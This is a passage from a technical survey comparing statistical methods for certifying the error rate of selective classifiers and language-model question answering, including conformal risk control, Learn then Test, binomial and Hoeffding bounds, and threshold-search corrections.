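SCRC-I, the other version, computes both thresholds once and reuses them. It requires independent examples and gives a high-probability guarantee by bounding the joint loss and coverage separately, as in the second view. On CIFAR-10, with a coverage target of 70%, a risk target of 10% and $\delta=0.05$, the observed risk was 9.6% and accepted images received 2.45 candidate labels on average. Xu and colleagues found almost no difference in performance between the two versions. They also describe a search over acceptance thresholds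 to make the label sets smaller, but say that their main theorem doesn't cover its output.

A developer who needs a single answer for each input can't use this approach. A system that outputs one label per input can lower its error rate only by changing which inputs it accepts, and finding the right inputs to accept requires labeled data.

### Stability in place of monotonicity

In the February 2026 paper on non-monotonic losses, Angelopoulos replaces monotonicity with a more general condition. A calibration rule is $\beta$-stable if its average loss on each of $n+1$ examples, when calibrated on the other $n$, is at most $\beta$ above the average loss of a reference rule that uses all $n+1$. If the reference rule has an expected loss of at most $\alpha-\beta$, the rule calibrated on only $n$ examples has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$. This result requires exchangeable data and a rule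 that does not depend on their order. Conformal risk control with a monotone loss has $\beta=0$, which recovers the original guarantee.

For selective classification, Angelopoulos bounds $\beta$ by

$$\frac{2\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}\;E[K]}{n+1},$$

where $K$ is now the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one example is left out. A good confidence score usually keeps $K$ small, because the running error rate crosses the target once and stays on the other side. The expected value depends on the unknown distribution, so Angelopoulos estimates $\beta$ by resampling the calibration data. He leaves a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work.

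On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate of $\beta$ was 0.006. Accuracy among accepted images was just below 90% without a correction and just above 90% with it. Learn then Test, an earlier method that gives a high-probability guarantee, accepted fewer images, and its results varied more from sample to sample.

The theorem limits the expected value of $Z+\alpha$, which is not the error rate among accepted answers. Wang, Ye and colleagues give the conversion:

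$$\frac{E[AL]}{E[A]}=\alpha+\frac{E[Z]}{E[A]}.$$

If the theorem leaves a slack of $\beta$ in the expected loss, the error rate among accepted answers can exceed the target by $\beta$ divided by coverage (also called retention). In the four-band population, a slack of 0.0021 at 26% coverage gives the excess of 0.8 points. At 1% coverage, the same slack would give 21 points. On ImageNet, where the classifier accepts most images, dividing by coverage makes little difference.

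Angelopoulos's corollary for selective classification adds $\beta$ to the target without dividing. Wang, Ye and colleagues observe that the conversion doesn't yield this corollary, and it can fail with the uninformative score. With a 40% error rate, a 20% target and 1,000 calibration examples, leaving one example out moves the threshold by roughly ten places or fewer on average, so $\beta$ is below 0.02. The corollary would guarantee an accuracy of at least 78% among accepted answers, but the true accuracy is 60%. The theorem itself holds in this case, because the system accepts so few predictions that the expected loss barely exceeds the target.

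*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restricts the search to a fixed grid of $m$ thresholds. For any bounded loss, the expected loss then exceeds the target by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, which is small when the sample size $n$ is large relative to the grid. For selective risk, this excess must also be divided by coverage.

### The repair: a safe anchor and a short search

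To remove the slack, Wang, Ye and colleagues start from an anchor, a threshold already known to be safe by a margin $\eta$, meaning that $E[Z]\le-\eta$ there. The margin equals the anchor's coverage times the gap between the target and the anchor's selective risk, so an anchor that accepts very little has a small margin even if nearly all the answers it accepts are correct. The method can then use the final calibration sample to loosen the threshold past at most the next $h$ calibration scores. It takes the most permissive threshold in that window that passes a count check.

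Their tighter certificate, SC-D, compares what the anchor saves with what the expansion could cost. By symmetry, a new input has a chance of at most $h/(n+1)$ of falling between the anchor and the edge of the window, and if it does, it adds at most $1-\alpha$ to the expected value of $Z$. The average guarantee therefore holds if

$$(1-\alpha)\,h\;\le\;(n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q),$$

where $q$ is an upper bound on the chance that the anchor fails its own check on the calibration sample. The other certificate, SC-S, uses a stability argument like Angelopoulos's and generally permits a shorter window.

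The window can be very short. Suppose the threshold in the running example truly has 40% coverage and a selective risk of 3%. Its margin at a 5% target is 0.008, the bound $q$ is 0.47, and the largest permitted $h$ is 4, so the method could add about four answers to the 400. The developer must also establish the margin from separate labelled data, and 1,000 inputs with these counts would not be enough.

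With that extra step, the average guarantee depends on a valid margin, which the certificate provides with probability $1-\delta$. Given a valid margin, the error rate meets its target on average over the final calibration sample and new inputs. The step also requires independent examples, whereas LEC's theorem assumed only exchangeability.

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the repair with four Qwen models on CommonsenseQA, TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They compared it with the original LEC and with a version of Learn then Test that runs an exact binomial test at level $\delta/20$ on each of 20 thresholds. The table gives the range of coverage over the four models at a 20% target, averaged over 100 random splits.

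| Benchmark | Anchor alone | SC-S | SC-D | Learn then Test | Original LEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 54–67% | 57–74% | 61–78% | 88–100% | 95–100% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81–93% | 87–100% | 93–100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| TriviaQA | 0.4–37% | 0% | 0.4–39% | 28–58% | 35–64% |

On CommonsenseQA, SC-D accepted 6 to 10 percentage points more predictions than the anchor. On TriviaQA it added almost nothing, because the certified margins were tiny. An anchor passed certification in only 2 of the 100 splits for one of the two smaller models and 28 for the other. SC-S never found a valid design there and abstained throughout, even when the anchor alone would have answered.

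The original LEC exceeded its target error rate in 21 of 60 combinations of model, benchmark and target, and 13 of those were on TriviaQA. The largest excess came at very low coverage, as might be expected from the conversion formula. With Qwen2.5-7B and a 5% target, LEC accepted answers to 2.6% of the TriviaQA questions, and 7.3% of those answers were wrong.

The repaired method's results don't support the argument that an average guarantee retains more answers. Learn then Test, which certifies the threshold actually deployed, accepted more than SC-D in 51 of the 60 combinations, both when it used the same number of labels and when it used only the final calibration sample. Neither method accepted anything in three combinations. SC-D accepted more in the other six, all on ARC-Challenge, by a quarter of a percentage point or less.

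## Where they part: how much coverage each bound costs

Learn then Test gets its good results with an exact binomial test. A developer could give the same high-probability guarantee with a looser inequality, or with two bounds instead of one, but would need more labels to reach the same coverage.

One bound is enough to certify selective risk, even though it is a ratio of two unknown averages, as the running example of 12 errors in 400 acceptances out of 1,000 inputs shows. Each method below has a total failure probability of 5%, which the two-bound rows split equally between their bounds. The last column gives the number of inputs each method would need to certify a 5% target if coverage stayed at 40% and the observed error rate at 3%.

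| What the developer bounds | Inequality | Upper bound on selective risk | Inputs needed for a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among accepted answers | Clopper-Pearson | 4.82% | about 920 |
| Joint error rate and coverage, separately | Clopper-Pearson | 5.65% | about 1,580 |
| Average of $A(L-\alpha)$ | Empirical Bernstein | 7.52% | about 3,140 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | Hoeffding | 9.12% | about 9,400 |
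| Average of $A(L-\alpha)$ | Hoeffding | 12.68% | about 23,400 |
| Joint error rate and coverage, separately | Hoeffding | 15.39% | about 31,800 |

The choice of inequality matters more here than the number of bounds. Replacing Clopper-Pearson with Hoeffding on the accepted answers adds 4.3 percentage points, while replacing one Clopper-Pearson bound with two adds 0.8. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how rare errors are in this sample. Empirical Bernstein uses the observed variance, so it falls between the exact bounds and the Hoeffding ones.

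The number of bounds matters much more with Hoeffding. Replacing one bound on the accepted answers with two separate bounds adds 6.3 points, because the range of the variable sets each margin, which is then divided by coverage.

Still, the 0.8-point difference matters because only the exact bound on the accepted answers certifies the 5% target. A developer would need roughly 660 more inputs to certify it with two exact bounds.

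So one bound on the ratio is enough when the loss is 0/1, the threshold is fixed and each independent input gets one decision. A second bound is still useful for other purposes, such as checking a coverage floor, as Cieślak and Czyżewski do.

Some developers use two bounds where one might be enough. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) certifies the selective risk of a deployed model over successive time windows, with bounds that stay valid however often the operator checks them. The certificate divides an upper bound on the accepted loss by the larger of a lower bound on coverage and a required minimum coverage. Using the required minimum is safe only if the true coverage meets it. If the minimum is 5% and the true coverage is 2%, dividing by 5% can understate the risk by a factor of 2.5. If the labelled examples in a window are independent, a single bound on the accepted losses would avoid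 the division.

### Low coverage and high error rates change the order

The order of the bounds in the table can change with the sample. Here are the same six bounds on three other samples, again with $\delta=0.05$. Coverage is 5% in the first two and back at 40% in the third, where 30% of the accepted answers are wrong.

| Bound | 400 of 8,000 accepted, 12 wrong | 50 of 1,000 accepted, 1 wrong | 400 of 1,000 accepted, 120 wrong |
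|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, accepted answers | 4.8% | 9.1% | 34.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two bounds | 5.8% | 14.9% | 38.4% |
| Empirical Bernstein, $A(L-\alpha)$ | 7.5% | 31.5% | 38.4% |
| Hoeffding, accepted answers | 9.1% | 19.3% | 36.1% |
| Hoeffding, $A(L-\alpha)$ | 30.4% | 79.4% | 39.7% |
| Hoeffding, two bounds | 47.9% | 100% | 45.6% |

The first sample has the same accepted answers as the running example and 7,000 more rejections. The bounds that use only accepted answers don't change, and the empirical Bernstein bound barely changes, but the two Hoeffding bounds that include rejected inputs become nearly useless. With a suitable method, low coverage therefore barely loosens the bound, provided that the developer can collect enough inputs to get the same number of acceptances.

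The second sample still has 1,000 inputs but only 50 acceptances. Every bound gets wider, and empirical Bernstein becomes looser than a Hoeffding bound on the accepted answers. The part of its margin that doesn't depend on the variance alone adds 17 points. Yu and Liu prove better scaling with coverage for the leading term, but that term dominates only with many more acceptances. *Knowing When Not to Answer* focuses its evaluation on moderate coverage because estimates from so few answers are unstable.

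At a 30% error rate, with 400 of 1,000 answers accepted, using two bounds instead of one loosens the result more than changing the inequality does. Replacing a single Clopper-Pearson bound on the accepted answers with a Hoeffding bound raises the upper bound on the error rate by 2.1 points, while replacing it with two Clopper-Pearson bounds raises it by 4.4. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst-case variance, and the variance of the 0/1 losses is close to that at this error rate. The number of accepted errors is also more strongly correlated with the number of acceptances than at lower error rates, and two separate bounds ignore that correlation. The single Hoeffding bound is tighter than the pair of Clopper-Pearson bounds once the error rate exceeds about 17%.

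Hoeffding also beats empirical Bernstein in the last column. Kotte shows that Hoeffding can certify a set of answers that empirical Bernstein misses only if the target is at or above a boundary that depends on $\delta$ and the number of accepted answers. At $\delta=0.1$, the boundary is lowest with 88 accepted answers, at 16.9%, and rises towards 50% as the number grows. Kotte's formula for the boundary applies to samples of at least 35 accepted answers. In Kotte's experiments with language models, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations of model, data set and score at a 30% target, against 41 for betting and 35 for empirical Bernstein. At a 40% target, the counts were 57, 55 and 48.

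Kotte also tried the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which is never looser than Hoeffding's and works for graded losses. It would be a sensible default when a developer can't count errors and doesn't know how much the losses will vary.

### How many error-free answers a certificate needs

The certification floor, the smallest number of error-free answers that can certify a target, depends heavily on the inequality. Suppose all $k$ accepted answers are right, and let $d$ be the failure probability left for this one threshold. The Hoeffding bound is then just its margin, and it is at or below the target when

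$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/d)}{2k}}\le\alpha\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k\ge\frac{\ln(1/d)}{2\alpha^2}.$$

For Clopper-Pearson, the chance of $k$ right answers in a row at an error rate of $\alpha$ must be at most $d$:

$$(1-\alpha)^k\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k\ge\frac{\ln(1/d)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

When the target $\alpha$ is small, the denominator in the second formula is close to $\alpha$, so Clopper-Pearson needs only about $2\alpha$ times as many answers as Hoeffding. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* gives both formulas and applies them to 200 calibration examples with $\delta=0.1$. Each example's score is a candidate threshold, so each threshold gets $d=0.1/200=0.0005$. The same calculation for the other bounds on accepted answers gives the two middle rows below. The betting row assumes the gambler never stakes more than one half, the cap Kotte and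 Basu use.

| Bound on accepted answers, $d=0.0005$ | 10% target | 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 73 | 149 |
| Betting, stake at most 0.5 | 156 | 308 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 195 | 389 |
| Hoeffding | about 380 | about 1,520 |

With 200 calibration examples, Hoeffding can't certify a 10% target even for a perfect system. A gambler who staked the maximum every time would need only 73 right answers, the same as Clopper-Pearson, but would lose everything at the first error. The cap on stakes prevents that loss but roughly doubles the minimum number of right answers.

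These minimums explain much of what happened in the simulations in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. With a 10% error rate at full coverage and a 10% target, average certified coverage over 100 trials was 54.5% for Clopper-Pearson, 49.4% for betting and zero for Hoeffding. Hoeffding certified nothing in eight of the nine combinations of base error rate and target.

### Basu's comparison of nine bound families

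In March 2026, Basu published a wider comparison that covers the assistant that reuses stored responses. The comparison defines risk as the joint error rate, so there is no choice between one bound and two, and its coverage figures don't apply to selective risk.

Basu trained a small text classifier on eight examples per class and tested it on two sets of real requests. MASSIVE has 1,102 requests in 8 classes, and NyayaBench v2 has 280 in 20. Half of each set went to calibration, which left 549 and 134 examples. Two larger benchmarks, CLINC-150 and Banking77, used simulated confidence scores. All methods searched 100 thresholds with $\delta=0.1$. Some divided $\delta$ among the thresholds, and others tested the thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, with the full $\delta$ for each test.

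The table gives the share of test requests that each method's certified threshold accepted.

| Bound | MASSIVE, 1% target | MASSIVE, 5% | MASSIVE, 10% | NyayaBench, 10% | NyayaBench, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, fixed order | 48.5% | 83.9% | 100% | 18.5% | 32.9% |
| Betting, fixed order | 6.0% | 83.9% | 96.0% | 18.5% | 41.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 6.0% | 70.5% | 94.0% | 14.4% | 26.0% |
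| Empirical Bernstein, fixed order | none | 67.3% | 94.0% | 3.4% | 23.3% |
| Hoeffding, fixed order | none | 51.5% | 94.0% | 3.4% | 26.0% |
| Empirical Bernstein, divided $\delta$ | none | 6.0% | 79.6% | none | 3.4% |
| Hoeffding, divided $\delta$ | none | none | 73.8% | none | 14.4% |
| Wasserstein | none | none | 62.7% | none | 12.3% |
| CVaR | none | none | none | none | none |

PAC-Bayes bounds start from a prior guess at the risk, which for NyayaBench came from MASSIVE. The last two families give stronger guarantees. The Wasserstein bound allows for a rise of one percentage point in the error rate after deployment, and the CVaR bound limits the average risk in the worst fifth of cases.

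In the tables for MASSIVE, Clopper-Pearson certified more coverage than betting at the 1% and 10% targets, tied at 5%, and fell slightly behind only at 2%. These results don't support Basu's description of betting as the tightest method that doesn't borrow data from another domain. The large difference at 1% probably comes from the cap on stakes. At that target, each example without an error multiplies the gambler's wealth by at most 1.005, so reaching the required 10 takes at least 462 of them. One error at the full stake cuts the wealth roughly in half, and 549 examples are then too few. Clopper-Pearson can certify the same target with two errors in 549 examples.

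The betting bound gave 8 points more coverage on NyayaBench at a 20% error target. This may not mean that its inequality is better, because each figure comes from a single split, and with 134 calibration examples, one or two errors can determine whether the search moves on to a looser threshold.

With more data, the differences between the bounds mostly disappear at loose targets. On CLINC-150, which had 11,250 calibration examples, certified coverage at a 10% target was 93.2% for Hoeffding with divided $\delta$ and 95.5% for betting. But at a 1% target, Clopper-Pearson certified 44.8% coverage and Hoeffding certified none.

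Basu's own contribution is transfer-informed betting. An ordinary adaptive gambler starts with no information about the error rate, so it guesses one half and bets poorly until the running average settles. Basu replaces the running average with a blend of that average and the error rate in a related domain where labels are plentiful. After $t$ examples, the borrowed rate has a weight of $50/(50+t)$, so it counts for half after 50 examples and very little after several thousand.

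A misleading source can slow the growth of the gambler's wealth, but it can't invalidate the certificate, because the stakes still depend only on earlier examples and fixed numbers. The printed proof gets the signs wrong at this step by assuming non-negative stakes and a true risk below the value under test, whereas an upper bound fails when it excludes the true risk. The conclusion still holds, because a bet against the true risk is fair whichever side the gambler takes.

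On NyayaBench, with MASSIVE as the source, transfer-informed betting raised coverage only from 5.5% to 6.9% at a 5% target, a difference of two of the 146 test requests. It matched ordinary betting at every other target. The two domains may be too different for the source to help much, as the classifier was wrong on 9% of MASSIVE test requests and about 44% of NyayaBench requests.

### What the confidence score allows

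Even with unlimited labels, the tightest bound would at best equal the true selective risk at each threshold. If that risk exceeds the target at every threshold, there is no threshold to certify. The true risk depends on the classifier and on how well the confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define the selective classification gap at a given coverage as the ideal accuracy among accepted answers minus the actual accuracy. An ideal system accepts every right answer before any wrong one. They trace the gap to five sources: noise in the labels, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, sampling noise, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the inputs.

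Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that the classifier is right on input $x$. At coverage $c$, let $S_c$ be the set of inputs the system accepts, and $S_c^*$ the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta$. The ranking term is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)=E[\eta(X)\mid X\in S_c^*]-E[\eta(X)\mid X\in S_c],$$

the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. The gap is exactly this term plus whatever gap would remain under the best possible ranking. (Rabanser and Papernot's attempt to bound that remainder by separate terms for label noise and model weakness is less secure, because their proof assigns both to an expectation that equals zero.)

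Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of easy inputs and 15% of hard ones, and half of all inputs are easy. Its overall error rate is 8%, and the target for accepted predictions is 5%. Three confidence scores rank the inputs differently. The first ranks all easy inputs above all hard ones. The second produces a ranking whose top half is four-fifths easy inputs and whose bottom half is one-fifth easy inputs, with random order within each half. The third ranks all inputs at random.

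| Confidence score | Error rate at 50% coverage | Ranking term | Highest coverage at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 1.0% | 0 | 70% |
| Partly informative | 3.8% | 2.8 points | 58% |
| Random | 8.0% | 7 points | 0% |

Choosing a different inequality cannot raise the values in the last column. Kotte breaks down the minimum share of abstentions in a similar way. For 0/1 losses, this share is the sum of two parts: a floor that the overall error rate sets for any method, here 3.2%, and an ordering gap that depends on the score. With the partly informative score, the system must abstain on about 42% of inputs, and nearly all of that is due to the ordering gap.

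Recalibrating the score usually doesn't help. If a developer replaces the scores with better-calibrated probabilities but keeps their order, the system accepts the same inputs at every coverage, so the numbers of acceptances and errors, and every bound computed from them, stay the same. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, can reorder a few inputs when there are more than two classes. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the ranking.

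They also measured the area of the gap over all coverage levels for Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. On the full exam, it was 0.107 for this model and 0.082 for a 12-billion-parameter version.

Weak scores are hard to combine into a better ranking. Kotte combined several scores with a logistic regression and measured the chance that a good answer ranks above a bad one, which is 50% for guessing. Combining the scores raised that chance by 0.4 percentage points on average, and never produced a certificate when none of the individual scores had.

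*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* reports the same limit on real detectors. For a detector of AI-generated images that ranked 83.5% of pairs correctly, Clopper-Pearson certified an average coverage of 10.3% at a 20% target error rate. Detectors of faulty machine sounds ranked at most 65% of pairs correctly and were tested on equal numbers of normal and faulty recordings. At the same target, every valid bound required them to abstain on almost every recording.

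## Where they part: choosing the threshold on the data that certify it

The bounds compared so far hold for a threshold that the developer fixed in advance, but few developers know a good one that early. Most try many thresholds on the calibration sample, then use the same labels to certify the one that accepts the most predictions. This search favours thresholds whose error rate on the sample is low by chance, so a bound that is valid for each threshold separately can fail for the one selected.

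### How a search breaks a valid bound

Suppose a confidence score carries no information and every answer has a just over 5% chance of being wrong, so no threshold meets a 5% target. A developer ranks the calibration answers by confidence, goes down the list, and computes the Clopper-Pearson bound with $\delta=0.05$ after every answer. The bound falls to 5% if the first 59 answers contain no errors, the first 93 at most one, the first 124 at most two, the first 153 at most three, or the first 181 at most four. Each of these events has about a 5% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is about 12%, and it grows as the list gets longer.

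The accepted sets overlap here, which limits how much trying several thresholds raises the chance of a false pass. With 20 separate groups of 400 answers, the chance that at least one contained 12 errors or fewer, and so passed, would be 52%.

Choosing the threshold from the scores alone does not invalidate the bound. Suppose the developer decides in advance to put the threshold at the 401st-highest calibration score and to count errors among the 400 answers above it. This threshold depends on the data, but once we know the 401st score, the 400 examples above it are independent draws from the part of the population that scores higher (assuming no ties). The number of errors among them is therefore binomial with error rate $R$, and the Clopper-Pearson bound holds exactly.

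A threshold placed just before the third error has two errors above it by construction, so the developer can't interpret that count as a binomial count. This problem arises when the labels influence the choice of threshold.

### The binary search in Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The binary search in Selection with Guaranteed Risk divides $\delta$ equally among its steps, so with 1,000 examples each of the ten steps gets $\delta/10$. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof treats every threshold the search visits as if it were fixed, but only the first is, at the middle rank. The errors at each threshold determine which one the search visits next, so the second is one of two possible ranks and the third is one of four.

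A union bound has to cover every threshold the search could have tested, not just those it did test. Step $i$ can land on up to $2^{i-1}$ ranks, so ten steps can reach essentially the whole sample. The published argument doesn't establish the guarantee because it divides $\delta$ by only ten. Covering every reachable rank means giving each a thousandth of $\delta$. For 12 errors in 400 acceptances at $\delta=0.05$, this would raise the bound from 5.9% to 7.8%.

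Testing each threshold at level $\delta/10$ is enough if the true selective risk never falls as the threshold loosens, though this takes a different argument. In that case every safe threshold is stricter than every unsafe one. If every test gives the correct result, the search follows a single path, which depends on the scores but not on the labels. If a safe threshold fails its test by chance, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are all safe. So the search can return an unsafe threshold only if one of the ten or fewer thresholds on that path passes when it should fail. Each does so with probability at most $\delta/10$, so the total probability of this is at most $\delta$.

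With real confidence scores, the risk is not guaranteed to rise as more predictions are accepted, and Geifman and El-Yaniv say that their theorem holds for any score. When the risk goes up and down, neither argument justifies dividing $\delta$ by only $\log_2 m$. The actual failure rate is probably far below what a sum over all ranks would give, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same examples, but this is not a proof.

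A smaller problem is that the pseudocode returns the last threshold tried, even if that one failed. It should return the last one that passed.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) avoids the difficulty by treating the search as a set of hypothesis tests. Each test's hypothesis is that a candidate threshold's risk exceeds $\alpha$, and rejecting it certifies the threshold. The test uses a p-value, which for right-or-wrong answers is the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the true risk were exactly $\alpha$. In the running example, this is the 3.6% already calculated.

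The procedure must keep the probability of certifying even one unsafe threshold at or below $\delta$. The developer may then deploy any certified threshold, including one chosen using the same data. Several methods provide this guarantee.

The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ equally among the $N$ candidates. It always works, but it doesn't account for the overlap between neighbouring thresholds, so its true failure rate is usually well below $\delta$.

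Fixed-sequence testing does not divide $\delta$ among the thresholds. The developer chooses an order before seeing the calibration labels, typically from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This guarantee holds even if the risk is not monotone. A badly chosen order can only reduce coverage, because the search may stop before it reaches a good threshold.

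To reduce that danger, the developer can start searches from several points in the order, say 20, and run the tests in each search at level $\delta/20$. Each search continues until its first failed test. This helps when the risk dips and rises, as in the toy system from the first section.

The last option is a uniform bound, which holds for all thresholds at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived one and optimised it carefully, but it performed poorly in practice. They attribute this to the fact that it solves a harder problem than the developer needs to solve.

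The table shows what the search costs in the running example, with 1,000 calibration inputs and $\delta=0.05$.

| How the developer searches | Failure probability per test | Bound for 12 errors in 400 | Error-free answers needed for a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preset threshold, or a preset order with a stop at the first failure | 5% | 4.8% | 59 |
| Binary search in ten steps | 0.5% | 5.9% | 104 |
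| Twenty starting points | 0.25% | 6.2% | 117 |
| Every rank in the sample | 0.005% | 7.8% | 194 |

Only the threshold in the first row can be certified at the 5% target, and fixed-sequence testing certifies it only if every stricter threshold in the sequence has also passed.

### ImageNet and the cut at 25 acceptances

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried selective classification on ImageNet with a residual network. They split the data into 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for validation, and repeated the split 100 times. The target error rate was 15%, with $\delta=0.1$, and the candidates were the 1,001 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. Across their experiments, they report that fixed-sequence testing certified considerably more than Bonferroni.

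On such a fine grid, the correction makes the test stricter. By a rough calculation, a threshold that accepts 2,500 calibration images passes a test at the full $\delta$ if its observed error rate is at most about 14.0%. With $\delta/1001$, the limit is about 12.4%.

They dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images "to avoid degeneracy". The strictest thresholds accept almost no images, and even zero errors on fewer than 15 images can't certify a 15% target at $\delta=0.1$. A search that began there would fail its first test and stop, however good the classifier. With 25 acceptances, the test passes if there is at most one error. The cut depends on how many images each threshold accepts, not on how many errors it makes. On a fine grid it amounts to starting near a preset rank, so it doesn't favour thresholds that made few errors by chance.

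Starting the search at a looser threshold, with 100 acceptances instead of 25, might have been wiser. If the true error rate at the strict end were 5%, the first 25 acceptances would contain two or more errors in about 36% of samples, and the search would then certify nothing. With 100 acceptances, the search allows up to ten errors, and at the same error rate it would fail in only about 1% of samples.

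### Two question-answering systems that skip the correction

COIN, the question-answering method of Wang and colleagues, computes a Clopper-Pearson bound at the full $\delta$ for every candidate threshold. Its formal definition keeps the loosest threshold for which that bound and the bounds at all stricter thresholds meet the target. This is fixed-sequence testing, but it starts with the strictest thresholds, which accept too few answers to pass. A threshold that accepts one answer has an upper bound of at least 95%, so a search that followed the definition would usually stop at once. The implementation, as described, drops the requirement on stricter thresholds and selects the loosest threshold whose own bound meets the target.

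Wang and colleagues argue that no correction is necessary because the true risk typically rises monotonically, or nearly so, as the threshold loosens. This doesn't justify the looser rule, because the protection against false certificates comes from stopping at the first failure. In the example of the uninformative score, the true risk is the same at every threshold, which satisfies the argument's condition, but the looser rule still issues a false certificate more than twice as often as $\delta$ allows.

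Dong and Shinnou prove a correct theorem for CIC, their method from July 2026, but their algorithm doesn't follow it. The theorem covers a grid of $K$ thresholds chosen in advance, each tested at level $\delta/K$. The algorithm uses every calibration score as a threshold and tests each at the full $\delta$. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but the loop continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes. They acknowledge that the exact guarantee is "most cleanly stated" for a grid chosen in advance, or with a further data split or correction.

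Their results over 100 random splits look good where certification is easy. The table gives the Clopper-Pearson version on CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Target error rate | Answers accepted | Test error rate | Splits with no certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 57.2% | 4.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 76.6% | 9.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% | 17.6% | 4.0% | 34 |
| Vicuna-13B | 5% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 86 |

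In the last row, only 14 splits yielded a threshold, and their average test error was above the target, as would happen if thresholds passed by luck. On TriviaQA with Vicuna-7B, a single split passed, with a test error of 5.7%. These figures don't prove that the guarantee failed, because the accepted test sets were small and repeated splits of one data set aren't independent. The failure probability is also defined over all samples, including those that yield no threshold. But a reader who sees only the issued certificates would find them less reliable than $1-\delta$ suggests.

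COIN's retention figures also need careful interpretation. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target, it kept 85% of the model's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment. With Vicuna-13B and a 25% target, the Hoeffding version kept 92%, 13 points more than the Clopper-Pearson version. This is surprising because the Hoeffding bound is never tighter than the Clopper-Pearson bound, so it can't accept more answers on any given sample. The scoring probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues record zero retention for any split whose test error rate exceeds the target, and the Clopper-Pearson version has error rates closer to the target, so more of its splits are scored as zero.

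### Cascades and graphs of tests

A cascade such as the two-model system in LEC requires choosing two thresholds. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) builds a cascade from language models that judge which of two responses is better. A cheaper judge goes first, and a stronger one takes over when the first one's confidence is too low. The guarantee covers agreement with human raters on the comparisons the cascade accepts. On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot responses, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement. The paper reports that the cascade guaranteed agreement above 80% while accepting almost 80% of the test comparisons, even with judges as small as Mistral-7B.

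Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that this guarantee assumes a judge disagrees with humans less often as its confidence rises, which may not be true in practice. They train a separate confidence estimator to improve the ranking. If the search tests thresholds in a preset order and stops at the first failure, a poor ranking lowers coverage but leaves the guarantee intact. A search that relies on monotone risk to skip thresholds would lose the guarantee as well.

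*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a cascade for question answering. A language model first answers from memory. If it is too uncertain, the system retrieves documents and the model tries again. If it is still too uncertain, the system abstains. Each candidate is a pair of uncertainty thresholds, one for each attempt, so the candidates form a grid with no single natural order from strict to loose.

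BalanceRAG tests the grid as a graph, starting with all of $\delta$ at one pair. If that pair passes, its share of $\delta$ moves to the two neighbouring pairs that each loosen one threshold by a step, and so on outwards. Under the default rule, a pair $d$ steps from the start receives $\delta/(d+1)$ once everything before it has passed, so the ten pairs nine steps away each receive $\delta/10$. The guarantee holds because the total share that unsafe pairs can receive before the first false certificate never exceeds $\delta$.

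Jia and colleagues use 40% of the calibration data to choose the starting pair. This choice can depend on labels because the later tests use only the other 60%. The main text describes starting from the most permissive pair that passes a test on the 40%, whereas the pseudocode uses the most permissive pair whose observed error rate there meets the target. The pseudocode's choice would usually be too close to the limit to pass a test on the remaining data.

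They compared the method with a cascade in the style of *Trust or Escalate*, which calibrates its two thresholds in turn, with $\delta/2$ for each. The figures below are for TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, on about 3,100 test questions per split.

| Method | Correct answers kept at an 11% target (error rate) | Correct answers kept at a 15% target (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 988 (9.6%) | 1,371 (13.7%) |
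| Retrieval for every question | 1,390 (9.5%) | 1,876 (14.1%) |
| Cascade calibrated stage by stage | 1,028 (9.4%) | 1,917 (13.2%) |
| BalanceRAG | 1,643 (9.9%) | 2,073 (13.8%) |

Calibrating in stages loses answers because each stage must meet the target alone, whereas BalanceRAG lets a very accurate stage compensate for a weaker one. On SQuAD v2, another question-answering benchmark, the staged cascade certified nothing with this model at targets below 15%. Retrieving for every question gave 1,546 correct answers there at an 11% target, slightly more than BalanceRAG's 1,484. On TriviaQA, with $\delta=0.1$, the error rate exceeded the target in fewer than 10% of splits for the two models whose distributions Jia and colleagues plot.

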